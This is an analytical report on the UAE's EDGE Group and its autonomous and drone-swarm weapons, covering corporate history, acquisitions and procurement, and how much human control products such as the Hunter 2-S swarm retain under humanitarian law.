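# EDGE Group and the UAE's autonomous weapons and drone-swarm industry

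## How EDGE was formed and what it makes

EDGE Group is a state-owned arms and technology conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It makes rifles, missiles, armoured vehicles and naval vessels. Much of its catalogue is uncrewed: helicopters, ground robots, armed drones such as Reach-S, and the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of small attack drones. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince and now the UAE's president, inaugurated the group on 5 November 2019. It had 19,000 employees in August 2026, when *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (Iskandarani, 2026) described it as the foremost Arab defence firm.

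### Two mergers

The UAE has traditionally imported its arms, and its domestic defence firms had different owners. Defense News, in *EDIC Acquires 5 More Companies* (2015), counted more than 80 registered defence companies in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ras al-Khaimah, at least 15 of them state-owned.

On 2 December 2014 Mubadala Development Company, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, and Tawazun Holding, the parent of several arms makers, announced that eleven firms would join a new company, the Emirates Defence Industries Company (EDIC). Some of the firms were their own subsidiaries, and the rest belonged to Emirates Advanced Investments Group (EAIG). The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Announces Launch of Integrated Defense Firm* (2014) reproduces the full official announcement, which names all eleven. The list leans towards services. It includes a mapping company, a flight academy and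 an aerospace logistics firm, as well as the vehicle maker NIMR Automotive and Tawazun Dynamics, a guided-weapons venture. Two of EDIC's four board members were major generals.

In February 2015, EDIC took on five more companies, including the pistol and rifle maker Caracal and Abu Dhabi Autonomous Systems Investments (ADASI), a developer of drones and other unmanned systems. Defense News reported that ADASI came from Mubadala, but EDIC, which was presumably better placed to know, put it under Tawazun in its own announcement, published by Zawya as *EDIC adds five new defence services companies, announces senior management* (2015).

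Saving money was one motive for merging. Ahmed al-Attar, an analyst at the Delma Institute in Abu Dhabi, told Defense News that setting up facilities and recruiting and training engineers cost a great deal, and that a single company could cut those costs and reach the scale it needed to export. EDIC was still modest, with 4,800 jobs and assets of 3.2 billion dirhams (about $860 million) from its first eleven firms.

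The November 2019 merger that created EDGE combined EDIC's subsidiaries with other firms from EAIG and Tawazun Holding and some independent organisations. EDGE Group said in *Mohamed bin Zayed Inaugurates EDGE, An Advanced Technology Conglomerate* (2019) that there were more than 25 entities but did not list them, and AIN complained in *"Edge" Consolidates 25 UAE Defense Companies* (2019) that details were sparse. When EDIC was created by an earlier merger in 2014, its founders talked about serving the armed forces better and competing for business in the region, while EDGE's founders promised autonomous capabilities, robotics and artificial intelligence in everything the group sold.

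### Owner, leaders and stated reasons

Abu Dhabi owns the group, but some firms in it also have other shareholders. Abu Dhabi Ship Building, the naval shipyard, is a listed company. In its report on 2019, it stated that private investors held about half its shares and EDGE controlled the rest.

The first chief executive was Faisal Al Bannai, an entrepreneur who had founded the mobile-phone retailer Axiom Telecom and the cyber-security firm DarkMatter. He is now EDGE's chairman and an adviser to the UAE's president. Mansour AlMulla was chief executive in early 2023, and Hamad Al Marar holds the post today. According to his official biography, EDGE Group's *Hamad Al Marar*, he was general manager of Tawazun Dynamics and later president of EDGE's Missiles & Weapons cluster. That cluster includes Halcon, which makes guided weapons, the Hunter munitions and Reach-S. By mid-2025 EDGE had six clusters;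 the other five were Platforms & Systems, Space & Cyber Technologies, Trading & Mission Support, Technology & Innovation, and Homeland Security.

Al Bannai explained the group's purpose in interviews around the Dubai Airshow in November 2019. He told Warner, in *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology*, that the goal was national sovereignty over a few critical defence capabilities. The UAE already spent heavily on defence, and he wanted to redirect that money into technology the country would build for itself and sell to allies.

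Al Bannai also wanted EDGE to help armies fight militias that build weapons from commercial technology. Two months earlier, drones had struck the Saudi oil company Aramco and temporarily shut down more than half of its production. Al Bannai said the drones' makers had used off-the-shelf components, and that anyone could quickly combine commercial technology and do a lot of damage with it. Militias with such weapons hide among civilians, so an army needs more precise arms and better intelligence to fight them. He believed that established arms companies were too slow and too expensive to supply these, and that EDGE would develop them faster and at lower cost.

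Yet when AIN asked him whether worsening security in the region had prompted the merger, he answered "Not really" and spoke of a unified strategy and the country's ambitions in technology. Both answers can be true. The UAE had begun consolidating its arms firms five years before the Aramco attack, so the drone threat better explains what EDGE set out to build than why it was formed.

Al Marar claimed in late 2025 that EDGE met 60 to 70 per cent of the UAE's needs in ammunition, weapon systems and drones, as Kamel (2025) reported in *Conflicts spark urgency for arms delivery, Edge CEO says*. The claim did not cover fighter jets or main battle tanks. The UAE also depended on the United States for its most advanced air defence. Nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the country during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and Iskandarani reported that it still relied on American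 Patriot and THAAD interceptors and had spent more than $8 billion on US weapons since the fighting began. The local industry may have done better against drones. Al Bannai said in May 2026 that locally made jammers accounted for 85 per cent of drone interceptions, though Albert Vidal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the figure difficult to verify independently.

### Growth

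EDGE had about 12,000 staff at its launch in 2019, 17,000 in November 2025 and 19,000 in August 2026. The number of companies in the group fell from more than 25 in 2019 to 20 in early 2023, then rose to more than 35 by July 2025.

EDGE's product range grew fastest. In January 2024, Ahmed Al Khoori, then the group's senior vice president for strategy, told Combs that it had gone from 30 products to about 160, at least 70 of them in the autonomous sector (*AI has changed defence industry expectations, says Edge executive*). The autonomous products he described included cargo drones for humanitarian aid and drones for firefighting, so the 70 cannot all be weapons. He expected artificial intelligence to drive most or all of EDGE's products within two or three years. The company displayed 218 systems at IDEX, Abu Dhabi's arms fair, in February 2025, according to the defence news site Quwa.

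EDGE's catalogue includes products that are still unfinished. Kamel reported that in November 2025 EDGE had more than 200 products on offer to the UAE's forces and had supplied more than 120 of them. The rest, roughly 40%, were to be ready within two years. A weapon that has appeared in public only at a trade fair may therefore still be in development.

By its own account, EDGE had sales of $5 billion in 2025, the same figure Al Bannai gave for revenue in 2019. The two numbers may not cover the same activities, and EDGE has published little data for comparing them properly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks the world's hundred largest arms producers, had left EDGE out since 2020 for lack of public data. SIPRI restored it in the ranking for 2024, in 37th place with arms revenue of $4.7 billion, as Kamel (2025) reported in *Record number of Middle East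 arms makers in global top 100*.

### Buying unmanned systems

Much of EDGE's unmanned range came from abroad, through three purchases in 2023.

In February it bought a majority of Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles with about 200 employees. Milrem had been looking for investment to expand, according to Breaking Defense's *Emirati conglomerate EDGE grabs majority stake in Estonian robotics firm* (2023). Milrem's products included the THeMIS, a vehicle that supports soldiers on foot; the Type-X, a combat vehicle meant to accompany mechanised units; and MIFIK, an autonomy package for land vehicles. The company had already sold to 16 countries, eight of them in NATO, as EDGE Group stated in *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics*.

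In November EDGE Group announced that it had acquired 52 per cent of Anavia, a Swiss manufacturer of unmanned helicopters of up to 750 kilograms. Anavia makes two models, the HT-100 and the larger HT-750. The UAE's Ministry of Defence ordered 168 of them in January 2026, as Binnie (2026) reported in *UMEX 2026*.

The same month, EDGE took a 50% stake in Flaris, a Polish company whose main product was a piloted aircraft, a five-seat, single-engine business jet that first flew in April 2019 (Aviation Week, *Edge Group Invests In Polish Light Jet Developer Flaris*). EDGE planned to convert manned aircraft into unmanned ones through a joint venture (EDGE Group, *EDGE Acquires 50% Stake in Flaris, Marking Strategic Expansion into Aviation Technology*). By February 2025, Flaris was showing a functional prototype of an unmanned jet, the Sinyar LAR3P, in Abu Dhabi. A Flaris engineer said the jet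 was mainly for surveillance and intelligence work, but Kalra (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, reported seeing it with four precision-guided glide weapons attached.

The Flaris case shows why buying is attractive. EDGE started with an airframe that already flew and exhibited an armed unmanned version fifteen months later. Al Marar made the same argument about engines in *Europe is our next big market* (Barone, 2026), saying that a company can spend years learning from scratch or find a partner and start tomorrow. In that interview, he named smart weapons, electronic warfare and autonomy as EDGE's three main technologies.

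Barreira reports in *UAE's EDGE Group to acquire Grupo Akaer in Brazil* that EDGE agreed in July 2026 to buy another company, the Brazilian aerospace firm Akaer, subject to regulatory approval. EDGE has also arranged a joint venture with the American company Anduril to design and build autonomous aircraft in the UAE. One product of that partnership is the Omen, a hybrid-electric drone that takes off vertically.

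### What "autonomous" can mean

EDGE applies the word "autonomous" to a cargo drone and to a weapon alike, so a few terms need exact meanings.

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It circles an area until it receives a target, then dives into the target, destroying itself in the attack. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange data and coordinate their own positions and tasks, so that one operator can direct many. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) at the United Nations. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts elements of a possible agreement.

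These categories only partly overlap. A loitering munition is not an autonomous weapon system if an operator chooses its target. A swarm is not one either if its drones position themselves in the air but a person makes every decision to attack.

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack. For example, a loitering munition might circle above a road, send its operator a picture of a truck, and keep circling unless she approves the strike. A weapon with a human on the loop may attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is a warship's gun that detects an incoming missile and opens fire unless an officer stops it.

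If the operator does not respond, the gun fires and the other weapon does not, so only the gun is an autonomous weapon system by the definition above. The difference may lie entirely in software. The same munition could wait for approval in one setting and attack without it in another, and nobody could tell which setting was in use from a photograph or the munition's stated range.

For most of their unmanned products, the autonomy that EDGE and its partners have described is autonomy of movement. The company's newest boats are an example. In November 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Italian boatbuilder Novamarine to explore unmanned vessels, with navigation and control software from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The institute's place in the structure is a little unclear. *EDGE explores unmanned vessel development and engine integration through new MoUs* (Bahtic,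 2026) describes it both as EDGE's and as the research arm of a separate state body, the Advanced Technology Research Council. Al Bannai chairs EDGE and is secretary general of the council, so the two are close in any case. Two weeks before the memorandum, EDGE led the integration of autonomous systems for a UAE Navy demonstration of unmanned craft, according to Naval Today's *EDGE supports UAE Navy trial of autonomous systems* (2026).

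The table sorts the main products by type. An entry about navigation does not show whether a vehicle chooses its own targets, because a vehicle that steers itself may still leave every shot to a person.

| Type | Products | What is known of their autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions | Hunter family, including the Hunter 2-S swarm | In the swarm version the drones exchange data and coordinate their own positions and tasks |
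| Larger armed drones | Reach-S; Sinyar LAR3P (prototype) | Both fly without a pilot aboard, which does not settle who or what picks the target |
| Unmanned helicopters | Anavia HT-100 and HT-750 | EDGE calls Anavia a developer of "autonomous air systems", a label for the aircraft and not for any weapon |
| Vertical take-off drone | Omen, with Anduril | The joint venture is for "autonomous air vehicles", again a description of the aircraft |
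| Ground vehicles | Milrem THeMIS and Type-X | Milrem has an autonomy package for land vehicles; EDGE did not say who approves firing when it announced the purchase |
| Boats | Planned vessels with Novamarine | Autonomous navigation and control from TII, at the stage of a memorandum |

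## The Hunter 2-S drone swarm and the operator's part in a strike

Most EDGE products sold as autonomous steer themselves. The Hunter 2-S drones also divide an attack among themselves, so it matters more which decisions their operator keeps.

### The weapon

Halcon unveiled the Hunter family at the Dubai Airshow in November 2021. Parakala (2021), in *Dubai Airshow 2021*, listed three tube-launched aircraft, the Hunter 2, 5 and 10, each named after its payload in kilograms. The swarming version of the smallest, the Hunter 2-S, followed on 21 February 2022 at UMEX, Abu Dhabi's fair for unmanned systems. It weighs 8 kg at take-off and has a wingspan of 1.44 metres. EDGE Group's *EDGE Unveils Swarming Drones Application for Unmanned Aerial Systems at UMEX 2022* (2022) gave fighter jets parked at a military base and an approaching convoy of armoured vehicles as examples of targets. The drones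 launch from a box of tubes that fits on the back of a truck. One of EDGE's pictures shows a box with 21 tubes, according to The War Zone's *UAE Shows Off A Compact Box Launcher Concept* (2022).

The design then changed substantially within about a year. The table compares Halcon's *Hunter 2-S* brochures from October 2022 and March 2023.

| | October 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 8 kg | up to 13 kg |
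| Wingspan | 1.44 m | 2.2 m |
| Payload | 2 kg fragmentation warhead | 2 kg including fuse |
| Cruising speed | 80 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Endurance | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Radio range | 10 km | 50 km |
| Launch rate | 21 drones in 60 seconds | 64 drones in 5 minutes |

By the later figures, a drone flying at 90 km/h takes about 33 minutes to reach the edge of its radio range, which leaves 12 of its 45 minutes of flight to find and hit a target. It could also fly beyond radio range, because it can cover more than 67 km in 45 minutes.

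The number of drones one operator can direct is less clear. Saeed Al Mansoori, then Halcon's chief executive, put it at 36 in February 2022 and hoped to reach 70 from a truck with three launchers, according to C4ISRNET's *Following first demonstration, Edge unveils swarming drones based on AI technology* (2022). Later that year, Shephard's *UAE eyes new loitering munition for its special forces* gave the maximum swarm as 21. The March 2023 brochure's figure of 64 is the number of drones a launcher can fire, which might well be more than the software can coordinate.

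### Two accounts of an attack

In a Hunter 2-S strike, a person or a machine has to launch the drones, search for targets, identify them, choose which to attack, decide how many drones to send at each, start the dive and, if necessary, call it off. EDGE and Halcon have given two accounts of some of these steps, which seem at first to conflict.

At the 2022 fair, Al Mansoori told Breaking Defense (*Swarming drones in Abu Dhabi*, 2022) that once the target is identified, the drones assess its size, shape and category and "decide how many drones are needed to destroy the target". The number might be two, four or five, and those drones then dive. He told C4ISRNET that an algorithm uses a main radio channel, which reaches every drone, to give each one its own mission. The same channel keeps the drones in their flight pattern when the swarm splits into smaller groups.

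In the other account, on EDGE Group's undated product page *HUNTER 2-S*, the drone flies itself to an area and circles there while searching. After a target is identified, "a remote pilot designates the target and activates engagement". The trade site Army Technology repeats this almost word for word. EDGE was already describing the weapon as having a man in the loop by September 2023, in a release that GCC Business News (2023) reproduced. EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics’ New Combat UGV with Loitering Munitions* carries the same description from Milrem, EDGE's Estonian subsidiary. These descriptions all come from the company, so they do not corroborate one another.

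Both accounts can be true. The pilot may choose a target and approve the attack, and the swarm may then work out how many drones to send. Auterion, a US-based company, divides the work in a similar way. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that in a Florida test a person set the mission and authorised the weapons, and the company's software then handled navigation, formation, spacing and the final approach.

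Both accounts start from a target that has already been identified, without specifying whether a person or software identified it. Other statements suggest that the software does. The September 2023 release describes the drones "seeking and classifying targets" before the human acts. Khalifa Al Tamimi, a design engineer at Halcon, told Gupta, in *How UAE-made drone swarms can defeat enemy ground targets*, that several drones identify targets faster than one, and that if one drone misses, others can identify the target. Al Mansoori also said the drones carried friend-or-foe systems. Such systems usually recognise friendly forces by a coded reply, so they would not distinguish a civilian bus from an enemy vehicle, since neither would send one.

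The accounts also don't describe what a drone does if it loses its radio link. It could circle until the link returns, crash somewhere harmless, or continue the attack. If it attacked a target the pilot had already approved, a human would still have made the choice. A drone that picked a new target after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon system, regardless of how the product page describes normal operation. Halcon's brochures mention neither a lost link nor an abort command. Manufacturers sometimes publish such details. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) lists a "Radio Silent" mode for an American anti-armour munition, which can operate without a control link before and after launch, and a mode for striking a set of coordinates without communications.

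### An example with 21 drones

Suppose an officer launches 21 drones of the larger 2023 type towards a road 30 km away. They arrive after 20 minutes with 25 minutes of flying time left. Two tanks, two light armoured vehicles, a fuel truck and a bus are on the road. The pilot looks at the drones' pictures and designates the four armoured vehicles as targets. The swarm sends five drones at each tank and two at each light vehicle, 14 in all, and the other seven keep circling.

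| Step | Who decides in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The officer | Assumed |
| Flight and search | The swarm | EDGE's product page |
| Identification | The swarm proposes labels and the pilot checks them | Assumed; EDGE mentions classification by the drones but no check |
| Choice of target | The pilot | EDGE's product page |
| Number of drones | The swarm | Al Mansoori, 2022 |
| Start of the attack | The pilot | EDGE's product page |
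| Final dive | The swarm | Al Mansoori, 2022 |
| Abort | Unknown | Neither account covers it |

The pilot's role in this example depends on what counts as a target. She picked four vehicles one by one. She could instead have designated "the convoy", the term EDGE uses in its own release, and left the swarm to distribute 21 drones among six vehicles. A human would still be in the loop, but software would decide whether to hit the bus.

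A similar problem arises if both drones sent at a light vehicle miss. The seven in reserve may need a new approval, or the first approval may cover them. Al Tamimi's remark fits either arrangement. Relying on the first approval is faster and makes better use of a swarm, but the vehicle may have stopped beside a house since the operator approved the strike.

### Nasu's legal analysis

Five weeks after the Hunter 2-S was unveiled, Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of law at the United States Military Academy, examined it in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022). He reached a favourable view from little public information. He took the Hunter 2-S to be an anti-materiel weapon, built to destroy aircraft and vehicles, and relied on media reports that a human operator selects its target.

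Nasu first asked whether the weapon is lawful in itself. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a particular military target, and he thought the Hunter 2-S would pass if it proved accurate and reliable enough. The law also forbids weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, but that rule protects people, so he thought it did not apply to a weapon designed for use against objects.

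The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks at military targets and spare civilians. Nasu pointed out that a camera cannot always tell the two apart, since an ordinary civilian vehicle becomes a lawful target if someone is using it to carry a bomb to a checkpoint. He thought militaries could avoid this problem by having a human select the target and using the drone's image recognition only to confirm that it has found the right object. The swarm also takes over some of the weaponeering, or matching of weapons to a target, which normally includes choosing how many drones to send. Nasu did not think this alone violated the principle. But an attack would be indiscriminate if commanders used the system knowing that its software had an intolerable risk of misidentifying objects.

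Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is still lawful. Nasu asked whether the drones could abort a strike if the picture did not match the chosen object or if civilians appeared nearby. The law does not require an abort function where none is feasible. But a loitering drone can return to circling, which is safer than steering a bomb already in the air to another point of impact, so he thought designers might have to consider an abort function.

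The last test, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nasu assumed that the drones would destroy targets mainly by the energy of impact and scatter few fragments. He therefore thought forces could plausibly use them without any risk to civilians, in which case they would not need to weigh proportionality.

Company material casts doubt on the assumption that the Hunter 2-S is meant only for use against equipment. Halcon's October 2022 brochure lists a fragmentation warhead, a common and lawful type that throws metal over an area. Milrem's September 2023 announcement, published as Spartanat's *Milrem Robotics lässt es Drohnen regnen* (2023), lists "soft targets" alongside light and armoured vehicles, a term that usually covers troops as well as unprotected equipment. If the Hunter 2-S is meant for use against people,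 the rule on unnecessary suffering applies, and proportionality can rarely be set aside. The number of drones then also matters legally, because five warheads beside an occupied building endanger more people than two. A pilot who approves a strike before the swarm's software has set that number cannot properly estimate the harm.

The premise that a human selects the target has held up better, at least according to EDGE, but the order of events differs from the one Nasu described. In his account, people select a target through a long process of evaluating intelligence and mission objectives, and the drone then confirms the object. On EDGE's product page, the drone searches first and the pilot designates a target afterwards. This gives the pilot a more recent picture, which helps with precautions, but it may also leave her only a few minutes to judge vehicles that the software has found and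 classified, with little other intelligence about them. In that case, Nasu's argument that human selection avoids the limits of image recognition is much weaker, because the software's labels may influence her choice.

### Tests, displays and use

In February 2022, Al Mansoori told C4ISRNET that one drone had left its tube that week, spread its wings, started its engine and flown, but that Halcon still had to develop its flight performance. He planned the first test of the complete system for 2023 and production by 2025. The March 2023 brochure, the product page and the September 2023 releases report no results from any such test. EDGE has therefore shown that it can launch a Hunter 2-S, but the only evidence that the system can divide targets among many drones is the company's own statements.

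Drone swarms are plausible. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials, though it describes today's technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" rather than as swarms. Using swarms in war is harder. Ukrainian officials cited in IISS's *UAVs* (2026) thought autonomous swarms were unlikely to arrive soon because of software and hardware problems.

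An order is weak evidence that a Hunter works. The UAE's armed forces ordered the larger Hunter 5 nine months before its first test flight, in a contract worth AED 1.1 billion that also covered the Hunter 2-S and Hunter 10. *Edge unveils Hunter 5 loitering munition prototype in test video* (Binnie, May 2024) describes footage of that flight, which took place in November 2023 at EDGE's range on Abu al Abyad island. Someone started the petrol engine by hand, and the prototype took off on fixed wheels and flew around the runway. Its wings did not fold, whereas EDGE's promotional image showed folding wings and what was probably a rocket booster. The video showed neither a launch from a container nor a strike.

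EDGE has also displayed the Hunter 2-S on Milrem's ground vehicles. Army Recognition's *IDEX 2023* (2023) reported Hunter 2-S launchers on the Type-X combat vehicle in Abu Dhabi in February 2023. That September, Milrem showed a smaller vehicle, the THeMIS, with the same munition at a London arms fair. A photograph suggested that it had room for four drones, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, UAE’s loitering munitions integrated* (2023). Milrem argued that the vehicle can carry the drones closer to the enemy, or behind enemy lines, and that robots cross those lines faster and more efficiently than manned units. But Ryan Bohl, an analyst at the risk consultancy RANE, told Breaking Defense that the drones' range was relatively short, so the vehicle would have to cross a fair amount of ground first, and that the tactical value of swarms was still in question.

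In Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company’s role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026), EDGE chief executive Hamad Al Marar was asked which of the group's systems had helped to defend the UAE in the 2026 war with Iran. He named SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL, which jam or deceive drones' radio and satellite navigation, but did not mention the Hunter family. His answer is poor evidence either way about whether the Hunter is in service, because the question was about air defence, in which a munition for attacking ground vehicles would have had little part.

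### SIRBAI and VORTEX-E

SIRBAI, a new Abu Dhabi company that exhibited at UMEX in January 2026, sells software that turns other makers' drones into a swarm. Much of its research came from TII, the state laboratory that also works on EDGE's boats. Its technology chief, Dario Albani, said in Breaking Defense's *UMEX opens with $240 million in contracts to EDGE Group* (2026) that one operator can direct a mixed group in which some drones watch, some attack as loitering munitions and some carry out electronic warfare. He said the drones make decisions on board from what they perceive around them. Al Mansoori described a narrower task in 2022, in which identical drones decided how many of them should hit a target.

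The company also addresses the loss of communications more directly than Halcon does. SIRBAI's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026) says that the swarm will keep operating under jamming or with a poor connection, "while maintaining operator oversight when required". "When required" could mean that the customer's rules always require a person to approve an attack, or that some missions need no operator oversight at all. "Oversight" is also a looser term than "approval" and would fit a human on the loop.

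SIRBAI called the product it launched at UMEX 2026 the Middle East's first AI-powered autonomous drone swarm technology, though EDGE had unveiled an AI-powered swarm at the same fair four years earlier. Albani told Alzaabi (2026), in *SIRBAI launches Middle East's first AI drone swarm platform at UMEX 2026*, that his company wanted to bridge the gap between swarms in the laboratory and in the field. "First" may be only marketing or may rest on a narrow definition, but it gives some reason to doubt that the Hunter 2-S was a finished swarm by then.

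EDGE signed a partnership with SIRBAI two days after the launch, as announced in EDR Magazine's *SIRBAI Partners with EDGE to advance AI-Powered swarming capabilities* (2026). The release first says the companies will "explore" using SIRBAI's software on EDGE's drones, but later says they will integrate it across the range, from portable drones to large combat aircraft, with functions for recognising targets and assessing threats. EDGE declared the technology ready for operations after watching a series of demonstrations, but the release gives no scenarios, numbers of drones or error rates. EDGE was also not an independent judge, because Al Bannai heads both EDGE and the parent council of TII, whose chief executive signed for SIRBAI.

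EDGE advertises much more autonomy for the VORTEX-E, an interceptor that destroys small and medium-sized drones by flying into them. It can work under manual control or in a "fully autonomous mode", according to Army Recognition's *UAE EDGE Develops New-Generation Counter-Drone Capability with VORTEX-E Autonomous Kinetic Interceptor* (2026). Its radar data, camera and software let it detect, classify and pursue a drone with minimal operator input. If it also attacks without approval in that mode, it is an autonomous weapon system, as a Hunter that chose its own targets would be.

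Errors with the two weapons would have very different consequences, though. A Hunter that misidentifies a vehicle may kill everyone inside. The VORTEX-E interceptor carries no explosive and is meant for uncrewed targets, so the danger comes from wreckage or from software that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. An operator also has less time to decide with the VORTEX-E. At its top speed of 350 km/h, it covers its full 24 km range in about four minutes, and drones can attack in large numbers. UAE forces had engaged 2,256 drones by 8 April 2026, according to a defence ministry count in Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026).

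EDGE did not demonstrate a live interception at the fair. Army Recognition reported hints of undisclosed field trials and expected deployment within 18 months, while Military Periscope's *VORTEX-E* lists the interceptor as still in development, with service possible in 2027 or 2028.

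## Reach-S, the Abu Dhabi arms fairs and sales at home and abroad

### Reach-S

EDGE often sells a weapon before finishing it. It did so with Reach-S, an armed drone that can stay in the air for a day and competes with the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Halcon showed a full-size model at the Dubai Airshow in November 2021, with four small guided bombs under its wings. The design was still at an early stage, and Parakala did not expect it to fly for at least a year.

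A prototype had flown by the time of the IDEX fair in February 2023. Aviation Week's *IDEX* put the first flight two weeks before the fair but also quoted a company official who described four flights in November, so the date is uncertain. The prototype had flown with a 50 kg dummy in place of its camera turret and had not yet carried weapons.

Early reports give different weights and wingspans for the Reach-S. TurDef's *UAV Unveiled the Twin of TB2 Bayraktar* (2021), citing the company's press release, gave a take-off weight of 400 kg and a wingspan of 10 metres. Parakala, reporting from the same show, gave 600 kg and 12 metres. Halcon's brochure *REACH-S* (2023) lists 640 kg and 12 metres, and later sources give similar figures.

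All three give a payload of 120 kg. At TurDef's figure of 23 kg per bomb, the four bombs on display weigh 92 kg, which leaves 28 kg for a turret that weighs about 50 kg. If the turret counts towards the payload, Reach-S cannot carry everything Halcon hung on the model.

EDGE promoted the Reach-S as cheaper than its rivals. Chairman Faisal Al Bannai told Binnie, of the defence publisher Janes, that the asking price for one aircraft would be $1.1 million without its ground control station, and that rivals cost $3.5–5 million. He also gave an asking price of $29,000 for the "Hunter S" loitering munition and said that competitors charged $110,000–170,000.

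In November 2023 EDGE announced that the UAE's armed forces had ordered 100 Reach-S, which at Al Bannai's price would cost $110 million before ground stations. EDGE is the only source for the order. According to Binnie's *Edge announces Emirati UAV orders*, the Tawazun Council, which manages purchases for the armed forces, announced a helicopter contract that same week whose value matched another EDGE drone order, but apparently did not mention Reach-S. The aircraft was still unfinished. EDGE Group's *EDGE Receives Order from the UAE Ministry of Defence for 100 REACH-S* (2023) reported two flight tests and a campaign of weapon releases, with a long-endurance test still to come.

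Fifteen months later Al Bannai told Binnie that the forces would get a different drone, the Jeer, at $499,000 each. "We are killing the Reach-S, along with every other product in the market," he said. EDGE had told its client of "a change of plan", with deliveries to start at the end of 2025. In January 2026 chief executive Hamad Al Marar named a third aircraft, the Jernas-S, as the successor to Reach-S. *DIMDEX 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that Al Marar put its cost at 20 per cent of a Reach-S and said Reach-S was still on offer.

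The table compares the three, using Halcon's brochure for Reach-S, EDGE Group's *JEER* (2024) and Barton's figures for the Jernas-S.

| | Reach-S | Jeer | Jernas-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 640 kg | 600 kg | 630 kg |
| Payload | 120 kg | 200 kg | 155 kg |
| Cruising speed | 145 km/h | 220 km/h | 220 km/h |
| Endurance | 24 hours | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| Radio range | 200 km | 200 km | 200 km |
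| Stated price | $1.1 million | $499,000 | about $220,000, if Al Marar counted from $1.1 million |

Al Bannai described the Jeer as having the same payload and performance as Reach-S, but according to its specifications it carries more, flies faster and has eight hours less endurance. The shorter endurance matters for border surveillance, which EDGE had advertised as an ideal use of Reach-S. The Jernas-S may be a revised Jeer under a new name, since their specifications are so close. None of these statements establishes that the armed forces have received any of the three aircraft.

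Halcon lists only take-off, flight and landing as automated on Reach-S. By that description it is a conventional armed drone, and no public evidence supports classing it as an autonomous weapon system.

### Buying at the fairs

Most of EDGE's announced contracts come from IDEX and UMEX. The exhibition company ADNEC Group organises IDEX with the Ministry of Defence and the Tawazun Council, whose spokespeople announce the council's purchases at press conferences during the fair. At IDEX 2025 and its naval counterpart NAVDEX, they announced 55 contracts worth AED 25.15 billion, according to Gulf Today's *55 contracts worth Dhs25.15b signed at IDEX and NAVDEX in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Al Defaiya's *IDEX & NAVDEX 2025 Conclude with Total Deals of US$6.85 Billion* (2025) reports that EDGE said it had won 16 contracts worth AED 10.65 billion, 42 per cent of the value of all deals at the show.

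So the buyer helps to host the fair, and the biggest seller belongs to the state. Tawazun is also responsible for developing the local defence industry, as Breaking Defense noted, so it has a reason to buy from EDGE beyond military need. A large total at IDEX is good evidence that the UAE intends to spend the money, but much weaker evidence that EDGE's products beat the competition.

The table lists the main purchases from EDGE. The 2023 values come from Binnie, and most of the 2025 values come from ADNEC Group's *IDEX and NAVDEX 2025 Secure AED 19.95 Billion in Contracts* (2025). Binnie's *UMEX 2024* (2024) covers the 2024 orders for ground vehicles, and Kalra's *UMEX 2024* (2024) covers those for helicopters. Binnie also reported the 2026 figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

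| Fair | Purchase | Type | Number | Value (AED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEX 2023 | Desert Sting 25 | Guided bombs | – | 4.7 billion |
| IDEX 2023 | Thunder P3 | Guidance kits for bombs | – | 2.14 billion |
| IDEX 2023 | Shadow 25 and 50 | Loitering munitions | – | 1.33 billion |
| IDEX 2023 | Hunter 2-S, 5 and 10 | Loitering munitions, one of them a swarm | – | 1.1 billion |
| UMEX 2024 | Tracked combat vehicles and THeMIS, from Milrem | Ground robots, many of them armed | 20 and 40 | – |
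| UMEX 2024 | HT-100 and HT-750 | Unmanned helicopters | 200 in all | – |
| IDEX 2025 | Mk bombs, second phase | Bombs | – | 4.36 billion |
| IDEX 2025 | Support for the navy | Ship maintenance | – | 1.92 billion |
| IDEX 2025 | GPS-Protect | Anti-jamming equipment | – | 227 million |
| UMEX 2026 | HT-750 | Unmanned helicopters, mainly for cargo | 92 | 1.396 billion |
| UMEX 2026 | HT-100 | Unmanned helicopters, mainly for surveillance | 76 | 661 million |

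Most of the money went to familiar weapons. Tawazun committed AED 9.27 billion at IDEX 2023, about three quarters of it for bombs and guidance kits and one quarter for loitering munitions. Two years later, bombs and ship maintenance made up 59 per cent of EDGE's total. The Hunter 2-S is the only weapon in the table that EDGE markets as a swarm.

EDGE Group's *EDGE Awarded Contract Worth AED 1.1 Billion to Supply HUNTER Loitering Munitions* gives no quantities, and these figures aren't enough to work out how many Hunters the UAE bought. AED 1.1 billion is about $300 million, enough for more than 10,000 munitions at the $29,000 that Al Bannai quoted. But the larger models presumably cost more, and the contract price may also include launchers and training.

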